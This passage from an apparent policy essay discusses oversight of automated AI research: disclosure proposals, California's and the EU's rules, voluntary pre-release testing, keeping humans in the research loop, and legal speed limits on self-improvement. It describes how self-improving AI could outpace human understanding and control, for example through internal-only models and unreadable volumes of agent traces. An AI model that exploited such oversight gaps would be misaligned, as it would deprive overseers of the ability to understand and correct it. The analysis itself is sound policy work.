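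Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) made an early case for such oversight. It recommended that companies extend their safety policies to models they use internally and share information about that use with governments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers think the growing use of AI in research could lead to systems that people no longer understand or control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. People who agree about what is happening can therefore disagree about what it means, which weakens the assumption that somebody will understand the traces.

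Axios adds that the workshop report considers policymakers too dependent on what companies volunteer. The report recommends more transparency and targeted reporting, but warns that badly designed requirements could backfire. A law that made companies report how much of their code AI had written could do so, because officials might rely on a precise figure that was a poor measure of the pace of research.

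In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in a letter to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The letter is evidence that employees can help make self-improvement visible to others. They see the inputs, the results and the failed experiments, so they can raise the alarm even when no outsider has noticed anything, though less effectively if confidentiality agreements stop them from giving details.

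Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes disclosure of five kinds of information:

- the science of general AI progress
- how well AI can do specific research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
- how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that set out how its models should behave

Training data has no heading of its own. If data is the main limit on self-improvement, it would make sense to add one, covering how much a company relies on expert work, robot trials, users' conversations and data from its own models. A sudden fall in the amount of human data needed for each new skill could be one of the clearest signs that AI systems had become more efficient learners. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the requirement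 applies to models that reach the European market, and a company could keep its best research model in-house.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, adopted in 2025, goes further on internal use. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send regular summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't demand to see those summaries. The law defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company whose research had doubled in speed would therefore have to report this only if its own assessment connected it with such a risk.

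Testing before release has a similar gap. A British minister said in a written answer of 3 December that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But companies take part by choice, and Ruberry reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Even if every company took part, the tests would reveal little about a model that a company used for research and never intended to sell.

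The question to the minister was about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model. A pause like this may protect the public from misuse, but it also removes the only sign of progress that everyone can see. If the company kept using the model for its own research, progress could continue without the public seeing it.

### Keeping people in the process

People could remain part of self-improvement instead of watching it from outside, as Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, proposed in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They would train AI systems specifically to work well with human researchers, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and interpreting the results, and would develop tests of how well the systems do this. They argue that this approach would bring breakthroughs sooner than removing people from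 the process, and would make research more transparent and easier to steer.

The proposal doesn't depend on any of the three premises about data. People would know what had changed because they had helped to change it, even if the work needed no outside data. It also suits each side's current strengths, since models are good at running experiments towards a clear goal but much worse at judging which research is worthwhile. Working together would also create records of how researchers make those judgements, although AI companies could later use the records to train systems that need researchers less.

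Today's arrangement is already close to this. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could do so soon, and people would then account for more of the delay. A day of human review adds one-seventh to a round of experiments that takes AI systems a week, but it makes a round that takes them an hour 25 times as long. A company that skipped the review would then quickly overtake one that kept it.

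White writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep people involved. Enforcing such a limit would require a much better way of measuring speed. If the law allowed companies to go at twice their earlier pace, regulators could not tell from METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 whether Anthropic had broken it. A rule requiring human approval for certain steps, such as starting a large training run, would be easier to check. Amodei has also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he supports giving them the same access as employees.

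People could be present and still not understand the work, though. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 3,000 years of full-time work. OpenAI's staff didn't need to read them all because a proof checker confirmed the result, but AI research has no equivalent. A test can show that a new model is better, but people who want to know why would have to rely on summaries, and AI systems would probably write most of them.
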